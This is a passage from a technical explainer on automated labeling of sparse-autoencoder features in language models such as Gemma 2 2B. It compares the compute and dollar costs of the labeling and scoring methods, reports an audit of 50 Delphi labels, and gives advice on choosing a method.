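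Finding the steering strength can take more compute than the steered run. Paulo and colleagues search for it by repeatedly narrowing a range of strengths and rerunning 30 prompts of up to 64 tokens each. Eight rounds of this would process up to about 15,000 tokens, 15 times as many as TokenChange steers.

### The explainer's bill

These figures exclude the language model that writes the labels, which takes more computation than everything else when labeling a whole dictionary. Llama 3.1 70B has about 35 times as many parameters as Gemma 2 2B, so it needs about 35 times as much arithmetic to process a token. The 40 snippets in a prompt from Paulo and colleagues contain 1,280 tokens. Processing them once with Llama takes as much arithmetic as running Gemma on about 45,000 tokens.

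By this estimate, running the explainer on about 70 features takes more computation than the 3.2-million-token corpus pass. Running it on all the neurons in Gemma 2 2B would take more than 3,000 times as much computation as the corpus pass. On a large dictionary, VocabProj therefore saves computation mainly by using a shorter prompt, which has 100 listed tokens and a paragraph of instructions. Skipping the corpus pass saves very little by comparison.

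Paulo and colleagues put the price of writing labels for a million features at $200. This looks low. Their scoring prices imply a rate of about $0.34 per million tokens, at which $200 would pay for fewer than 600 tokens per label, less than half the length of the snippets alone. The real price at that rate would be at least $435 per million labels. Either way it is small next to the price of checking the labels, which they estimate at 2024 prices for 100 test snippets per feature:

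| Scoring method | Price per 100,000 features | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | $50 | n/a | 0.32 |
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | $3,600 | $31,500 | 0.60 |

Simulation is OpenAI's original token-by-token test. Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the label and each snippet into vectors, then measures how close they are. The other prices in the middle column are for Llama 3.1 70B. The human ratings covered 81 features, so the correlations are rough, but they suggest that simulation tracks human judgment no better than fuzzing, which costs a fifth as much. Embedding scoring is cheap, but its scores are too weak to use for much beyond a first sort.

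The savings from using a smaller explainer model outweigh the loss in label quality. Labels from Llama 3.1 8B had a median fuzzing score of 0.70, compared with 0.76 for labels from the 70B model and 0.75 for labels written by people. Showing the 70B model 10 snippets instead of 40 lowered its score to 0.73.

Output-side labels incur these costs too. Every method except self-explanation requires an explainer model, and a label that describes a feature's effects has to be tested against those effects. Paulo and colleagues give no price for their intervention score, but it requires generating 60 short passages per feature and searching for an intervention strength.

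Agents that revise their labels cost far more. DAFI uses 758,000 language-model tokens per feature, while TokenChange uses 4,840. At $0.34 per million tokens, labeling 16,384 features would cost about $4,200 with DAFI and $27 with TokenChange. Liu and colleagues tested a general-purpose coding agent, Claude Code, on the same kind of task. When they set no limit, it used 13.3 million tokens per feature, and its labels met all their criteria for 19 of 25 features. When they held it to a budget based on DAFI's usage, its labels met all the criteria for only two features.

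### Where the methods fail together

Most output-side methods work well for features near the output. They generally get worse for earlier features, but the reasons differ between methods, so switching methods for an early feature may only replace one source of error with another.

The methods also all tend to return a label even when there is nothing to describe. Detecting this takes less computation for VocabProj, because Liu and Deng's criteria can sort every list in a dictionary from the weights alone, while steered text and self-explanation need extra runs of the model as controls.

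The methods fail for different reasons, so a disagreement between two of them can be informative. If VocabProj gives a clear theme and TokenChange gives none, later layers may be canceling the direct effect, or the feature may need a context that random prompts rarely supply. Steering on a few texts that activate the feature would help distinguish these two explanations. If TokenChange gives a theme and VocabProj doesn't, the effect probably comes through later layers. Agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence in the last few layers, where they measure almost the same thing.

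A result from one setting may also fail to hold in another. Arad and colleagues improved steering in Gemma 2 9B by using their output score to discard features. Liu and colleagues tried the same filter on 500 concepts in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Across different levels of strictness, it did slightly worse than no filter, while selecting features with DAFI's labels did 23% better than no filter and 31% better than the output score.

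The two studies differ in too many ways to show why their results differ. Arad and colleagues used a larger model, a different judge and different instructions, and they allowed steering factors up to 100. In Liu and colleagues' smaller model, scores fell once the factor passed 2, and at 3 or above the text was mostly repetition. Text with high output scores often no longer followed the instruction. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the test on the 9B model, so the original result may well hold for that model.

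A good label does not guarantee a useful feature. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared SAEs across several model sizes and designs and found a gap between how interpretable their features are and how well they steer the model.

### An audit of 50 labels

In the LessWrong post on automated interpretability mentioned earlier, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked how often an ordinary activation-based pipeline goes wrong. They took the first 50 features of an SAE in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and labeled them with Delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released. They then compared each label with one written by a person on five criteria, including accuracy on weak activations and a clear statement of any effect on the output.

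Nineteen of the 50 labels failed:

| Problem | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Apparently an output feature, not identified as one | 7 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |

In seven of the 50 cases (14%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 26%), the researchers judged that an effect would describe the feature better. The share is probably lower in the model as a whole, because this layer is in the last quarter of the network, where features with describable effects are most common. The count also depends on the researchers' judgment. Still, it directly estimates what a pipeline loses by never using the output, and labels that were too broad or too narrow caused an equal loss.

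Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that could look at promoted tokens and steer the model. It cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, or $6,400 to $28,000 for a dictionary of 16,384. On 27 features it averaged 81.6% across detection, fuzzing and embedding scores, slightly below Delphi's 83.8%. It rarely used the steering tool, because the information from steering did not raise those scores. In one run it tried 45 rewordings to gain two percentage points.

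Labels by human experts, who could use steering, averaged only 67.6%. One expert wrote that a feature anticipates a next token related to applications. This label scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5%. The expert may have been right about what the feature does, but detection measures only how well a label predicts where the feature activates. Optimizing a pipeline for detection and fuzzing scores will therefore tend to favor input-side labels, even if the pipeline collects evidence about outputs. Some of the experts' labels also scored low because they were long and had many qualifications, which made them harder for a scorer to apply.

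### Choosing a method

For steering, VocabProj is a sensible starting point because searching a whole dictionary for token lists related to the desired effect takes almost no compute. The next step is to test the candidates on the model with TokenChange, which takes about 2,000 tokens per feature. Prompts from the intended application are better than random ones for this test, since effects depend on context. The last step is to read text generated at several steering strengths and compare it with text generated by steering in a random direction that changes the output as much. Given the mixed results with the output score, this step seems more trustworthy than any single filter. For features in early layers, the first-order version of Query Lens is a better starting point than VocabProj.

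MaxAct is a better starting point for someone who wants to detect a topic, using snippets from the whole range of activations. The label then needs testing on near misses. An agent can be worth its price here, because a monitoring system may rely on only a few features, and a dollar for each is trivial. On a test of 100 features that counts both missed activations and false alarms, labels from the agent DAFI scored 91.4%, and those from SAGE, the other agent, scored 78.3%.

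For a rare feature, VocabProj and TokenChange may have to supply the first label. A reasonable next step is to scan the vocabulary, which tests every token without requiring a guess about the feature's theme. The scan processes 512,000 tokens. For one feature in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, it found 22 tokens, including Italian words for "in the", that appeared in none of Neuronpedia's 45 examples. However, a scan that uses only one context can miss every token that activates a feature. Another feature in that layer responded to no token placed directly after the start token, but 39 tokens, including "soundness" and "flawless", activated it after the word "Despite".

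For a whole dictionary, the best value comes from running the corpus through the model once, projecting each feature once, and giving the explainer both kinds of evidence in a single prompt. The projections add almost nothing to the cost, and the explainer needs a prompt for each feature anyway. Liu and Deng's criteria can be used to choose which token lists to include. In Gemma 2 2B, that would mean including a list for about a quarter of the features and leaving it out for the rest, at the risk of losing some readable lists. Scoring every label is seldom worth the money, because a random sample of 1,000 estimates the overall pass rate to within about three percentage points. Steering can be postponed until someone wants to use a particular feature.
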